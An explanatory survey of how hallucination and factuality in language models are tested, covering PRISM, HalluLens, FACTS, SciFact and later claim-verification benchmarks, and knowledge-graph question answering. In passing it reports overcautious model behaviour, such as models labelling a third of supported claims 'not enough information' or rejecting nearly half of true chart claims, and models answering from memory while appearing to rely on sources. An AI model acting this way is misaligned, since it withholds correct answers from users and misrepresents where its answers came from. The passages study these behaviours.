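Suppose a hospital lowers the recommended dose of a drug. A nurse gives a model the new guideline and asks for the dose, but the model's training text contains the old dose. Even a model that scored perfectly on a test of last year's doses could answer with the old dose, and a test that supplies no documents would not detect this error.

However, a model that trusts every document will repeat a newspaper's misprint. The tester therefore has to decide which source the model should rely on, as Liu and colleagues' definition of hallucination requires. In the hospital, it should be the new guideline, but if the document were a satirical article, it should probably be the model's memory.

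A wrong dose could also have several causes. The model might have stuck to its memory, misread the guideline or made an arithmetic mistake. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tried to separate causes like these. They distinguish four kinds of error:

- a *knowledge error*, where the model's weights hold wrong or outdated information;
- *missing knowledge*, where the weights lack the information;
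- a *reasoning error*, where the model has the facts but combines them badly;
- an *instruction-following error*, where the reply breaks an explicit rule, such as a ban on commas.

Each of PRISM's 9,448 items belongs to a set meant to provoke only one kind of failure. For missing knowledge, the researchers used private information, invented entities, and news from after most of the models' training had ended. For reasoning, they used problems that state all the necessary premises. When a model fails an item, PRISM attributes the error to the kind of failure that set was meant to provoke, without inspecting the model.

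This works only to the extent that each set tests a separate ability. A competition mathematics problem may state all its premises and still depend on a theorem that the model doesn't know. PRISM also calculates its "hallucination rate" as 100 minus the score, so a reply that uses a forbidden comma counts as a hallucination, as does one that invents a fact. Most of its instruction-following errors aren't hallucinations in the sense of false or unsupported statements.

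A single score hides differences in the kinds of errors the 24 models made. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average error rate, at 13.9%. Gemini 3 Pro was close behind at 14.3% and made the fewest reasoning and instruction-following errors, but its rate for missing knowledge was 12.8%, more than twice GPT-5.2's 5.6%. The researchers also ranked the models by each type of error and compared the rankings using a *rank correlation*, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and around 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.68 between knowledge and reasoning errors, but only 0.26 between knowledge and instruction-following errors.

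Reducing one kind of error can also increase another. When Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on worked mathematics solutions, its error rate in mathematics fell from 95% to 89%, but its rate of knowledge errors rose from 43% to 67% and its rate of instruction-following errors from 35% to 62%. This result comes from one small model and one narrow set of training data, so it doesn't show that such increases are usual.

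The researchers then looked at cases where the prompt conflicted with what the model had memorized. They plotted *attention*, the weight a model gives to each part of its input as it writes. When the prompt contained evidence against a memorized claim, the model's attention was spread over general terms rather than focused on the evidence, and its answer drifted back to the memorized claim. When the model had not learned the relevant facts, its attention went to misleading text in the prompt, and it confidently repeated the false information.

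If this pattern is general, models resist correction on familiar subjects and are easily misled on obscure ones. The evidence is thin because it comes from example cases in a toy dataset, and attention is an uncertain guide to why a model gave an answer. Still, it suggests that a good test needs both accurate documents that correct a model's mistaken memory and false documents that the model should question.

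### Claims that nobody asked about

A short question tests one claim, but a request to describe a drug may produce a page with dozens of them. If each of 40 claims has a 98% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole page is right is

$$0.98^{40} \approx 0.45.$$

In real text, one mistake often leads to another, so errors cluster and the true figure will differ. But a model can be very reliable on single claims and still make at least one error on most of the pages it writes.

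The error may be in a detail that the user never asked about. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a model had to describe a photograph of a mural that shows the first nine letters of the alphabet. It got all four essential facts right, including the two yellow letters that spell "hi". It then added that the artist's signature appears in white on the mural, but her name is in black below it.

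This gap may not matter much in practice. Thousands of short questions sample a large part of what a model knows, so a model that does well on them should also write more accurate pages. We can partly check this with HalluLens, in which Bang and colleagues gave the same 13 models both short questions and requests for longer answers.

One benchmark separates factuality from hallucination, which it defines by what the model had access to. A hallucination is *intrinsic* if the output conflicts with the prompt or isn't supported by it, and *extrinsic* if the output is inconsistent with the training data. Hallucination and factual error call for different remedies. Teaching a model to decline when unsure reduces hallucination but adds no knowledge, while retrieval can supply facts the model never learned.

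The distinction is harder to maintain in the test itself because HalluLens uses Wikipedia as a stand-in for the training data, assuming that most advanced models trained on it. If a model repeated a falsehood it had learned from another website, its answer would be consistent with its training data, but HalluLens would still count it as a hallucination if it contradicted Wikipedia.

The benchmark has three new tasks. PreciseWikiQA generates a new set of 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia pages each time, so that models can't memorise the answers. LongWiki has 250 requests that need a reply of at least a paragraph. A language model splits each reply into separate claims, and the system checks them against Wikipedia passages. NonExistentRefusal asks about invented things, such as an animal called "Penapis lusitanica", so any description of them must be made up. The table shows five of the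 13 models.

| | Short questions: correct | Short questions: wrong when answered | Long replies: claims supported | Invented things treated as real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.6% | 45.2% | 71.0% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.8% | 50.2% | 52.4% | 40.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.6% | 26.8% | 56.9% | 6.9% |
| Mistral Nemo | 24.2% | 75.5% | 38.1% | 83.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 17.7% | 51.3% | 65.2% | 39.8% |

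Models that are more accurate on short questions also tend to have a higher share of supported claims in long replies, with a rank correlation of 0.49 across all 13 models. Claude 3 Haiku ranks tenth on short-question accuracy but second on supported claims, partly because it declined 64% of the short questions, which lowered its accuracy. If the models are ranked instead by how often they were wrong when they did answer, the correlation rises to 0.62. Short questions therefore give some information about long replies, but they can't replace checking the long replies themselves.

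Even for GPT-4o, which did best on long replies, 29% of claims were unsupported, or about 12 on a page with 40 claims. Some of these may be true but absent from the passages the system found, and the automatic verdicts matched human judgments only 76.8% of the time. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are an outdated guide to current systems.

Questions about invented things reveal a weakness that ordinary factual QA can't detect, where every question has an answer. GPT-4o was the most accurate model on short questions but treated 42% of the invented things as real. Llama 3.1 405B did so 7% of the time, but it declined 57% of the short questions that had answers. A tester needs both figures to tell whether a model rejects invented things in particular or declines questions in general.

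### Do the same models do well with every source?

The FACTS suite tests memory, searching and reading separately. A factual QA score could stand in for the other tests if all three depended on one underlying ability.

| Part | What the model works from | What counts as accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric (memory) | 2,104 short questions, with no tools | Gemini 2.5 Pro finds that the answer matches the accepted one |
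| Search | 1,884 questions and a web search tool, the same for every model | Gemini 2.0 Flash finds that the answer matches the accepted one |
| Grounding (document) | A document and a request that needs a long reply | Two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, look for unsupported claims and check that the reply meets the request; their scores are averaged |
| Multimodal (images) | About 1,500 questions about images | An automated judge finds that the reply covers the essential facts, which people listed beforehand, and contradicts nothing in the list, the image or common knowledge |

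The overall FACTS score is the average of the four. Google DeepMind (2025) released 3,513 of the examples, while Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, holds the rest privately and runs the tests. Cheng and colleagues reported results for 15 models, including these five:

| | Memory | Search | Document | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% | 74.2% | 46.9% |
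| Grok 4 | 58.6% | 75.3% | 54.7% | 25.7% |
| o3 | 57.1% | 74.8% | 36.2% | 39.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% | 58.3% | 41.5% |

Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between memory and document scores is only 0.28. OpenAI's o3 came fourth on memory and fourteenth on documents, while GPT-5 mini came fourteenth on memory and seventh on documents.

Part of this could be because some models guess more often than others, since GPT-5 mini declined 68% of the memory questions. But ranking the models by the share of *attempted* memory questions they got right raises the correlation only to 0.34. Reply length may also matter, because a judge fails a document reply for a single unsupported claim, and longer replies have more chances to include one.

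The correlation between search and document scores is even weaker, at 0.04, but this figure is probably misleading. The researchers removed every search question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, and for one group they also removed those that a Gemini model could answer with search. These filters put Gemini models at a disadvantage, and the two Gemini 2.5 models came thirteenth and last on search. Without those two, the correlation between search and document scores rises to 0.54, while the correlation between memory and document scores falls to 0.18. Fifteen models from four companies are too few for precise estimates, but how well a model answers from memory seems to be a poor guide to how well it sticks to a document.

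Different models also led different parts of the benchmark in later results. In the standings Doroshenko (2026) listed in *AI Benchmark Digest* on 25 March 2026, GPT-5.2 led on documents with 76.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on search with 85.6% and memory with 78.9%, and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on images with 46.9%. The highest average was 67.7%, about one percentage point below Gemini 3 Pro's score in the original paper, so the two sets of results may not be directly comparable.

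### What supplying a source can fix

Giving a model access to sources doesn't by itself show where its answer came from. The search part of FACTS provides a search tool, but the grader still compares only the final answer with the accepted one. A model that answers "October" from memory gets full marks even if it reads nothing. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee a question requires search, because models have different training data. Removing the questions that one model could answer from memory reduces the problem, but other models may still be able to answer some of the remaining questions that way.

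To close this gap, a test has to require the model to cite the passage that supports its answer, and the grader has to check that passage. Even then, the model could answer from memory and find a matching passage afterwards. Editing the passage so that it no longer matches the memorized answer would expose this.

Edited documents would also show whether a model follows evidence that contradicts what it learned in training, if the instructions state which to follow. The instructions in the document part of FACTS do this by restricting models to the supplied text. But the documents are ordinary ones from the web, which will often agree with what a model has learned. For tests of such conflicts, HalluLens refers to FaithEval, an existing test that supplies contradictory or factually incorrect text.

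Supplied sources help least with coverage. A document gives the grader something to check every claim in a reply against, but a person or a model still has to do the checking. Cheng and colleagues tested their judges on 320 replies that people had already rated. The published rates imply that 68 of these replies were not grounded and 252 were. They also imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 of the ungrounded replies and wrongly rejected 42 of the grounded ones, while GPT-5 caught 46 and wrongly rejected 69. A judge that approved everything would have missed all 68 ungrounded replies, yet it would have agreed with the human ratings 79% of the time, more often than either of the chosen judges.

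Checking is easier in a claim verification test such as SciFact, where the grader compares a verdict and a few sentences with experts' annotations instead of judging a page of free text. But such a test covers only the claims the tester chose, and it measures how well a model judges statements rather than how many unsupported ones it would write.

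## Scientific claim verification: judging a statement against papers

Scientific claim verification starts from a statement instead of a question. A system must find papers with evidence for or against the statement, identify the sentences containing that evidence, and give a verdict. Wadden and colleagues introduced the task in 2020 with SciFact. Later tests have reused its claims or verdicts but changed what the system reads.

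### How people wrote and labeled the claims

SciFact's annotators wrote claims based on citation sentences, in which scientists mention earlier findings and cite the papers that reported them. Each claim had to state a single finding that one source could confirm. One citation sentence combined a call for research on a signaling pathway in fat tissue with a finding from two genetic studies that signaling by the molecule IL-6 plays a major role in cardiovascular disease. The annotator kept only the finding: "IL-6 signaling plays a major role in atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease."

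The writers did not see the cited abstracts, so they couldn't copy their wording. This makes it harder for a system to succeed by matching words. It also means some claims have no evidence in the cited abstract, for instance because the finding appears only in the body of the paper. Other annotators then read the cited abstracts and found evidence in 63% of them.

Scientists usually cite papers that agree with their own statements, so this method produces few false claims. To create claims that the abstracts refute, an expert rewrote existing ones to mean the opposite, mostly by reversing the direction of an effect. "A high microerythrocyte count protects against severe anemia" became a claim that a high count raises vulnerability to it. The expert skipped claims that needed an obvious "not", because a model could learn to treat that word as a sign of falsehood. The drawback is that nobody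 had made these false claims. In HealthVer, a collection of claims about COVID-19, the contradicted claims come from the real world, and *Robust Claim Verification Through Fact Detection* (2024) describes them as more challenging than those in other datasets.

SciFact's 5,183 abstracts include the cited papers and distractors. As distractors for each citation sentence, the researchers added five papers that the same article cites in a different paragraph, because these often cover similar topics. Annotators labeled each pair of claim and cited abstract "support", "refute" or "not enough information" (NEI). For "support" and "refute", they also marked every *rationale*, a minimal set of sentences that justifies the verdict by itself. About 94% of the rationales are a single sentence.

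The researchers had 232 pairs independently labeled a second time, and agreement on the verdict was 0.75, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even trained readers sometimes disagree about what an abstract shows, so no system should be expected to match every label.

### From a claim to a verdict

Wadden and colleagues' baseline system works in three steps. It first finds the three abstracts whose words most closely match the claim, giving more weight to rare words. A language model then scores each sentence in those abstracts and selects the likely evidence. Finally, a separate model reads the claim and the selected sentences and gives a verdict. If no sentence was selected, the verdict is "not enough information" (NEI).

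A system can go wrong at any step, including the last. For example, the baseline misjudged the claim that rapamycin slows aging in fruit flies. The evidence was that feeding rapamycin to adult *Drosophila* extends their life span. To label this evidence as support, a system must identify *Drosophila* as a fruit fly and treat a longer life as a sign of slower aging. Other mistakes involved the direction of an effect or the meaning of a statistic.

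### Why the sentences should count too

SciFact includes the claim "Antibiotic induced alterations in the gut microbiome reduce resistance against *Clostridium difficile*". Annotators marked two sentences in one abstract, either of which is enough to support it. One says that antibiotics reduce the gut's resistance to this bacterium, and the other that the altered gut favours the bacterium's growth.

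Suppose the abstract also says that the researchers gave mice an antibiotic and collected samples, and a model answers "support" but cites only that sentence. The verdict is right, but the sentence reports no result, so it gives a reader no reason to believe the claim. The model gets full credit for this abstract if the grader checks only the verdict, but none if the grader also requires a complete rationale.

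Wadden and colleagues scored two versions of their system both ways. One was trained only on claims about Wikipedia articles, and the other was also trained on SciFact. The figures are F1 scores out of 100.

| | Right abstracts supplied: verdict only | Right abstracts supplied: verdict and evidence | System searches: verdict only | System searches: verdict and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia training only | 66.3 | 51.8 | 48.2 | 36.4 |
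| With SciFact training | 74.7 | 72.7 | 47.4 | 46.5 |

When the systems had to search for abstracts, their verdict scores were almost the same, but they differed by ten points when the systems also had to provide evidence. About a quarter of the Wikipedia-trained system's correct verdicts lacked a complete rationale, compared with about 2% for the other system.

A model could still score well on the joint measure by producing its verdict from memory and then picking a sentence that fits. The baseline's final model receives only the claim and the selected sentences, so it can't use anything else in the abstract. A general-purpose chatbot that writes its verdict and citation together isn't limited this way.

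### What "not enough information" means

In factual QA, "I don't know" describes the model's knowledge and is never the accepted answer. A verdict of "not enough information" (NEI) is about the text, so it can be right or wrong. The abstract that supports the folate claim doesn't contain enough information to judge the B12 claim, so NEI is wrong for the folate claim and right for the B12 claim. A grader can therefore give credit for abstaining when the abstract doesn't settle the claim.

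The credit for a correct "not enough information" (NEI) verdict depends on the scoring. Accuracy over the three verdicts gives it a full point. SciFact's F1 scores count only the abstracts that contain evidence, so a correct NEI earns nothing directly, though it avoids a false "support" or "refute" that would lower precision. A system that always answered NEI would have an F1 of zero.

NEI is also a weak form of abstention, because it doesn't let a model report its own uncertainty. A model that can't determine whether a sentence supports a claim must still choose one of the three verdicts. If it chooses NEI, it labels the evidence as insufficient to settle the claim, which may be false.

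Lakshmi Narayanan P, Narenkarthik K and Naren Kumar C (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, tested how three small open models use the three verdicts. They combined 448 claims from SciFact with 1,587 from CliniFact, a set of claims from clinical research. For each claim, a program picked the five most relevant sentences from the source, and the models judged the claim from those sentences alone. The last three columns show how many claims with each label each model identified correctly.

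| | Accuracy | Supported | Contradicted | NEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 80.8% | 63% | 80% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1% | 74% | 39% | 93% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.2% | 82% | 27% | 80% |

Llama 3.1 has the highest accuracy even though it missed most of the contradicted claims, which make up only 7.5% of the set and so barely affect accuracy. Qwen3 answered NEI for 64% of all claims, including a third of the supported ones, although only 50% of claims are labeled NEI.

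Some of this apparent overcaution may be due to evidence missing from the five sentences. If it was missing, NEI was the correct answer given what the model saw, even though the grader counted it as wrong. On a separate set of SciFact claims, the program's top five included at least one sentence marked as evidence 94% of the time. The researchers didn't run the same check on CliniFact, which provides about two-thirds of the supported claims.

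The mix of datasets also makes the scores hard to interpret. All the NEI claims come from CliniFact and all the contradicted ones from SciFact. A program that recognised a claim's source from its style and answered "support" for SciFact and NEI for CliniFact would be 65% accurate without reading any evidence.

The researchers then added a second, much weaker model and gave a verdict of "support" or "contradict" only when both models agreed. Otherwise the combined system answered NEI. This lowered accuracy by 5 to 6 points. With Qwen3, it corrected 11 wrong verdicts and overturned 133 right ones. Agreement was still a useful sign of reliability, since Qwen3 and the second model were right 91% of the time when they agreed. The mistake was to turn disagreement into NEI, which claims that the paper lacks enough evidence, because two models may disagree about a paper whose evidence is clear. In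 the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tried on SimpleQA, disagreement led to an abstention, which makes no claim about any text.

### When missing evidence counts as refutation

In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a different rule for claims without evidence and gave it to every system they compared. A claim counts as refuted if the papers contradict it or if a thorough search finds nothing to substantiate it. A system may answer "uncertain" only when relevant papers exist but are ambiguous, incomplete or in conflict.

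For example, if a system can search only the two abstracts that SciFact lists for the B12 claim, the correct verdict is NEI under SciFact's rule but "refute" under the other rule. The opposite claim, that B12 deficiency *lowers* homocysteine, gets the same verdicts. If "refute" meant "false", the two "refute" verdicts would together imply that B12 deficiency has no effect on homocysteine, which is wrong.

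Ai and colleagues avoid this contradiction by using "refute" to mean only that the evidence doesn't justify accepting the claim, not that the claim is false. This is a reasonable standard for a database curator, who should leave out protein interactions that nobody has demonstrated. But a reader who sees only the word "refuted" will probably take it to mean "false".

The rule also depends heavily on how well the system searches. The real literature contains support for the B12 claim, but a poor search would miss it and produce a false refutation. Ai and colleagues saw this happen on 406 claims from molecular biology. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 read a single abstract chosen by experts, its verdicts matched 60.3% of the labels. With five abstracts from an ordinary search, the figure fell to 52.2%. In both cases, it answered "refute" too often.

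#### What the agents achieved

The full test, ProClaim-eval, has 718 claims from five databases that experts maintain. Many of the refuted claims are real scientific mistakes, such as objects that astronomers announced as planets and later rejected. Claims from the same database share a sentence pattern, so the wording reveals little about whether a claim is true.

The researchers' own agent, ProClaim, searches for papers, extracts relevant facts, and stores each one in a file with its source and a note on whether it supports the claim. A small trained program then estimates whether the evidence is sufficient. If not, the agent searches again, using what it has already found. The table shows how often the verdicts matched the labels. It also includes the score for a program that always gives the more common label, which can be calculated from the published counts.

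| Database | Claims | Always the more common label | Claude Sonnet 4.6, no papers | Claude Sonnet 4.6, five abstracts | ProClaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConnectomeDB (signals between cells) | 305 | 60% | 53% | 48% | 78% |
| SIGNOR (protein interactions) | 101 | 62% | 63% | 66% | 80% |
| ExTRI (gene regulation) | 125 | 61% | 21% | 60% | 72% |
| NASA Exoplanet Archive | 102 | 54% | 7% | 36% | 66% |
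| NUBASE (states of atomic nuclei) | 85 | 91% | 5% | 13% | 52% |

On all 718 claims, ProClaim matched 73% of the labels, compared with 68% for both Claude Code and Codex, two general-purpose agents with the same search tools. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but ProClaim also used several times as much computing. Ai and colleagues tested how much the stored facts helped on a sample of 200 claims. The same model matched 77% of the labels when it read the extracted facts, 70% when it read the full papers and 65% when it read the abstracts. This suggests that extracting the evidence before judging a claim helps.

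No claim has the label "uncertain", so the scoring counts an abstention as an error, the same flaw that Kalai and colleagues found in popular benchmarks. On the nuclear claims, Claude Sonnet 4.6 without any papers abstained 95% of the time and gave almost no wrong verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained 7% of the time and was wrong on about 62% of the claims, yet it scored 31% on the main measure, compared with Claude's 5%. ProClaim has the best score on these claims, but a program that always answered "support" would have scored 91%. The paper also reports measures that give both labels equal weight, on which such a program would score much lower.

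ProClaim-eval doesn't grade the evidence either. ProClaim records a source for every fact, so a person could trace its verdict, but its score would be the same if those sources were irrelevant.

### Claims that fail only when the parts are combined

Experts who reverse a claim usually change one prominent detail, so a system can reject the reversed claim by checking that detail alone. *When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) presents claims for which this shortcut gives the wrong answer.

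Suppose a trial reports that average pain fell from 60 to 40 on a drug and from 70 to 45 on a placebo. The claim that pain fell from 60 to 40 on the drug, a greater improvement than on the placebo, is false, because pain fell by 20 points on the drug and by 25 on the placebo. A reader has to combine the two results to notice the error, since the numbers in the claim are right and it sounds plausible that a drug would beat a placebo.

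To produce many such claims, the researchers started from true claims in three existing tests, which use clinical trial reports, scientific tables and charts. For each claim, GPT-5-mini listed five facts that appear directly in the source, then combined them into intermediate relationships and final conclusions. It introduced an error into one of the relationships or conclusions, left the five facts unchanged, and wrote a claim based on the error. People removed claims that were ambiguous or had turned out to be true, which left about 200 for each kind of source.

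In this task, a model should accept a claim if the evidence supports every part of it and reject it otherwise. For four of the eight commercial models, the table gives the share of ordinary false claims each model rejected, followed by the share of the new false claims.

| | Trial reports | Tables | Charts | True chart claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94% → 89% | 93% → 91% | 93% → 88% | 56% |
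| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92% → 86% | 93% → 90% | 95% → 83% | 53% |
| o4-mini | 91% → 77% | 88% → 77% | 88% → 63% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 87% → 74% | 89% → 74% | 87% → 61% | 76% |

All eight models did worse on the new claims, by 2.0 to 26.7 percentage points. The models with the smallest drops were not necessarily better at reasoning. On charts, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rejected almost half of the *true* claims, so some of their success comes from a general tendency to reject claims.

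Stricter instructions didn't solve the problem. When the researchers told Gemini 3.0 Flash to reject any unsupported claim, it rejected more false claims but also more true ones, and its results moved towards those of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The instructions changed how readily it accepted a claim, much as an error penalty changes how readily a model answers a question.

A drop in accuracy could mean that the models overlooked the relevant facts. To test this, Liu, Rao and colleagues gave the models a list of the basic facts, which didn't consistently help, but adding the intermediate relationships did. When the list also included the final conclusions, the models were almost perfect on trial reports and tables, though not on charts. The models could evidently use the right comparison when given it but often failed to make it themselves. Because a model wrote the new claims, they may also differ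 from the old ones in style, which makes the size of the drop less certain than its cause.

### Evidence that nobody labeled

SciFact's collection of about 5,000 abstracts is tiny compared with the scientific literature. *SciFact-Open* (Wadden, Lo and colleagues, 2022) uses 279 of SciFact's claims and expands the collection to 500,000 abstracts. That makes about 140 million claim-abstract pairs, far too many for people to read.

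They therefore used *pooling*, a method from research on search engines. They collected the 250 pairs that each of four verification systems scored as most likely to contain evidence. Experts labeled the 732 pairs that remained after duplicates were removed, and found evidence in 251. Adding 209 pairs from the original dataset brought the total with evidence to 460. Every other pair counts as NEI by default. The researchers also stopped scoring rationales, because marking the sentences was too expensive.

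All the tested systems did much worse on the larger collection. The best F1 score fell from 72.5 to 52.4, and one system's fell from 68.2 to 36.4. Most of that second drop came from false alarms, because a collection with 100 times as many abstracts has many more that look relevant but aren't.

However, some apparent false alarms may be correct. If a system finds a paper that supports a claim but the experts never saw that pair, the benchmark counts the system's verdict as an error. To estimate how much evidence was missing, Wadden, Lo and colleagues checked how many of the 209 original pairs the pooling method would have found. It would have found 171 (82%), which suggests that a moderate amount of evidence is missing.

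A later study, *Large Knowledge Model* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the gaps in SciFact-Open's labels are much larger. Huang, Hu and colleagues gathered candidate papers from SciFact-Open's own search system and from one they built. They added a claim-paper pair whenever two automated judges agreed that the paper contained evidence and on whether it supported or contradicted the claim. This increased the number of pairs from 460 to 1,125. If all the additions are right, the original labels covered only 41% of the known evidence.

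They may not all be right. In the original pooling, experts found evidence in 29% of the pairs that a single system had nominated. When all four systems agreed, experts confirmed 6 of 10. The judges in the 2026 study include a newer and probably stronger model, but agreement between automated judges is still a poor substitute for human review. The team was also testing its own search system. On the enlarged set, that system found 818 of the pairs and the older one found 443. But the older system found at least one relevant paper for 90% of the claims, compared with 85% for the team's system, and tended to rank its first relevant paper higher.

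In the larger collection, papers also often don't address exactly what a claim says. No claim in SciFact has both supporting and refuting evidence, but in SciFact-Open, 16 of the 81 claims with at least two relevant abstracts have both. For example, most of the evidence contradicts the claim that drinking alcohol reduces the risk of cancer, but one abstract suggests that it may reduce the risk of *thyroid* cancer. Annotators examined 206 pairs for this problem and found that in 44% of them, the evidence was broader or narrower than the claim, or about something closely related. One claim says that teaching hospitals provide better care, while the supporting abstract covers only women with gynecological cancers. The label is "support", but someone who repeated the claim based on that abstract would be going beyond the evidence.

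### Claims that go too far

A claim can exaggerate a real finding without being simply false, and three verdicts don't give a grader a good way to record this. In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) scored claims from 0, for a claim that matches its evidence, to 1, for a clear overstatement. They extracted 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine-learning papers and compared each claim with the rest of its own paper.

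Eight language models assigned the scores, both with and without seeing the paper's reviews. Seeing the reviews raised the average score by only 0.028. Two researchers then rated 30 claims by hand, and their ratings agreed fairly well with the models' scores, at 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Thirty claims is a small check for a dataset labeled entirely by models.

The team trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to predict the scores from a claim and its evidence. On a measure where 1 means an exact match, training raised its result from 0.32 to 0.58. The best larger model without such training reached 0.49. The small model may have partly learned the habits of the eight models that wrote the labels.

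In a further experiment, the researchers reworded a claim from one paper while keeping the evidence fixed. The paper studies how a model's *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent sentences, move during training. A version claiming to "formally prove" that the embeddings converge at the origin scored 0.85, because the paper contains measurements but no proof. A version saying that observations "suggest" such movement is one of several dynamics scored 0.1.

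These scores are sensible, but the experiment can't show whether the model was comparing the claim with the evidence or reacting to strong words. The phrase "formally prove" might get a high score even in a paper that contains a proof. To find out, the researchers would have to keep the wording fixed and change the evidence.

### Can a model reach the verdict from memory?

Wadden and colleagues trained a model to judge SciFact's claims without any abstracts. It was 44.5% accurate, only slightly better than the 41% it would have scored by always answering "support". The same type of model was 75.7% accurate when given evidence.

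This result shows that the wording of the claims doesn't reveal the answers. It is weak evidence about whether models can judge the claims from memory, because the model tested, RoBERTa-large, is far smaller than current ones and contains much less knowledge of biology. Without papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did considerably better on parts of ProClaim-eval. It gave a verdict on about three-quarters of the ConnectomeDB and SIGNOR claims, and roughly 71% of its ConnectomeDB verdicts and 85% of its SIGNOR verdicts were right.

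Ai and colleagues tried to remove claims that a model could judge from memory. For three of the databases, they discarded claims that a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, got right without papers in all five attempts. Claude abstained on most of the remaining claims, but it still did well on the supported claims from SIGNOR, which they had also filtered this way. A larger model may be able to judge claims from memory that a smaller one can't, so testers would need to repeat the filtering for every new model.

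Reading papers makes surprisingly little difference on PubMedQA, an older test of questions about findings in biomedical research. When Huang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 500 of these questions and no papers, it answered 77.2% correctly. With their search system, it reached 81.4%, a net gain of 21 questions. With another search source, its accuracy fell to 76.6%, below its score without papers. The 81.4% alone therefore doesn't show that the answers relied on the retrieved papers, since the model could have got most of them right without any.

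A test can't forbid systems from using memory, because they may need background knowledge to interpret the evidence. In one example from Wadden and colleagues, the claim is about injury to the heart, while the evidence reports higher levels of troponin. To connect the two, a system needs to know that troponin is a protein in heart muscle and that high levels indicate damage. It should still base its verdict on the evidence.

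Changing the evidence can separate these two uses. Wadden and colleagues point out that replacing "higher" with "lower" in the troponin sentence would turn support into refutation. A tester could likewise edit the folate abstract to say that folate deficiency *lowers* homocysteine. The edited abstract would refute the usual claim, even though the claim is true. Deleting the evidence from another copy would make NEI the right verdict. A model that ignores the abstract will give the same verdict for the original and both altered copies, so it can be right about only one of the three.

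## Knowledge-graph question answering: answering from recorded facts

Scientific claim verification depends on reading prose, whereas knowledge-graph question answering (KGQA) starts from facts already broken into triples. A system receives a question in ordinary language and access to the graph, and must return the set of entities that answers the question.

### From a question to a set of entities

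Suppose a small graph covers five invented drugs. Each cell to the right of a drug's name represents one triple, such as (Abrixol, treats, Marlow fever).

| Drug | treats | acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Abrixol | Marlow fever | protein K1 |
| Benzarin | Marlow fever | protein K2 |
| Corvium | Marlow fever | protein K2 |
| Deltane | Marlow fever | protein K3 |
| Estrine | Tarn disease | protein K2 |

"Which drugs treat Marlow fever?" takes one step. The system starts at the disease, follows the "treats" links backwards and finds Abrixol, Benzarin, Corvium and Deltane. "Which proteins do the drugs for Marlow fever act on?" takes two steps, because the system has to find the drugs before it can look up their proteins, which are K1, K2 and K3. "Which drugs treat Marlow fever and act on K2?" requires the intersection of two sets. Four drugs treat the disease and three act on K2, but only Benzarin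 and Corvium do both.

To answer the intersection question, a system links the words "Marlow fever" and "K2" to entities in the graph, chooses the relations "treats" and "acts on", and combines them into a query. In a simplified form of SPARQL, a common query language for graphs, the query would be

`SELECT ?drug WHERE { ?drug treats MarlowFever . ?drug actsOn K2 }`

The database returns every entity that can take the place of `?drug` in both patterns.

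Any of these steps can go wrong. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) used triples from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. When a question asked where the poet Alexander Pope is buried, the linking step matched his name to the wrong people, so the triples were about Alexander von Humboldt, Jenson Button and Alex Salmond.

A system can also lose the answer by narrowing its search too early. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) gives the example "Which American directors have worked with actors who won the Best Actor Oscar?", for which the graph lists 97 winners. An agent that keeps only the three most promising entities at each step drops 94 of them, along with any director who worked only with those 94.

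Systems differ in how much they leave to the language model. If the model only writes the query, the database supplies the answer. More often, a program retrieves a *subgraph*, the part of the graph around the entities in the question, and the model reads its triples and writes the answer. Other systems use agents that explore the graph over several steps, and in many of these the model also writes the final answer. Whenever the model writes the answer, it can include information from its training data instead of from the retrieved triples.

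### Scoring a set

The usual score is F1, which combines precision and recall. Suppose a model answers the one-step question with Abrixol, Benzarin and Estrine. Two of its three entities are correct, so its precision is 2/3. It found two of the four correct entities, so its recall is 1/2, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \frac{2}{3} \cdot \frac{1}{2}}{\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{2}} = \frac{4}{7} \approx 0.57.$$

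F1 still rewards some guessing. It has the same form as SimpleQA's F-score but counts entities instead of questions, so adding an entity raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. In this example, adding a fourth drug raises the expected score if the drug is more than 2/7 (about 29%) likely to be correct. An empty answer scores zero, the same as a completely wrong one.

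Some papers report a *hit* rate instead, which counts a question as answered if at least one correct entity appears. The answer above would be a hit, even though it misses half the correct drugs and includes a wrong one.

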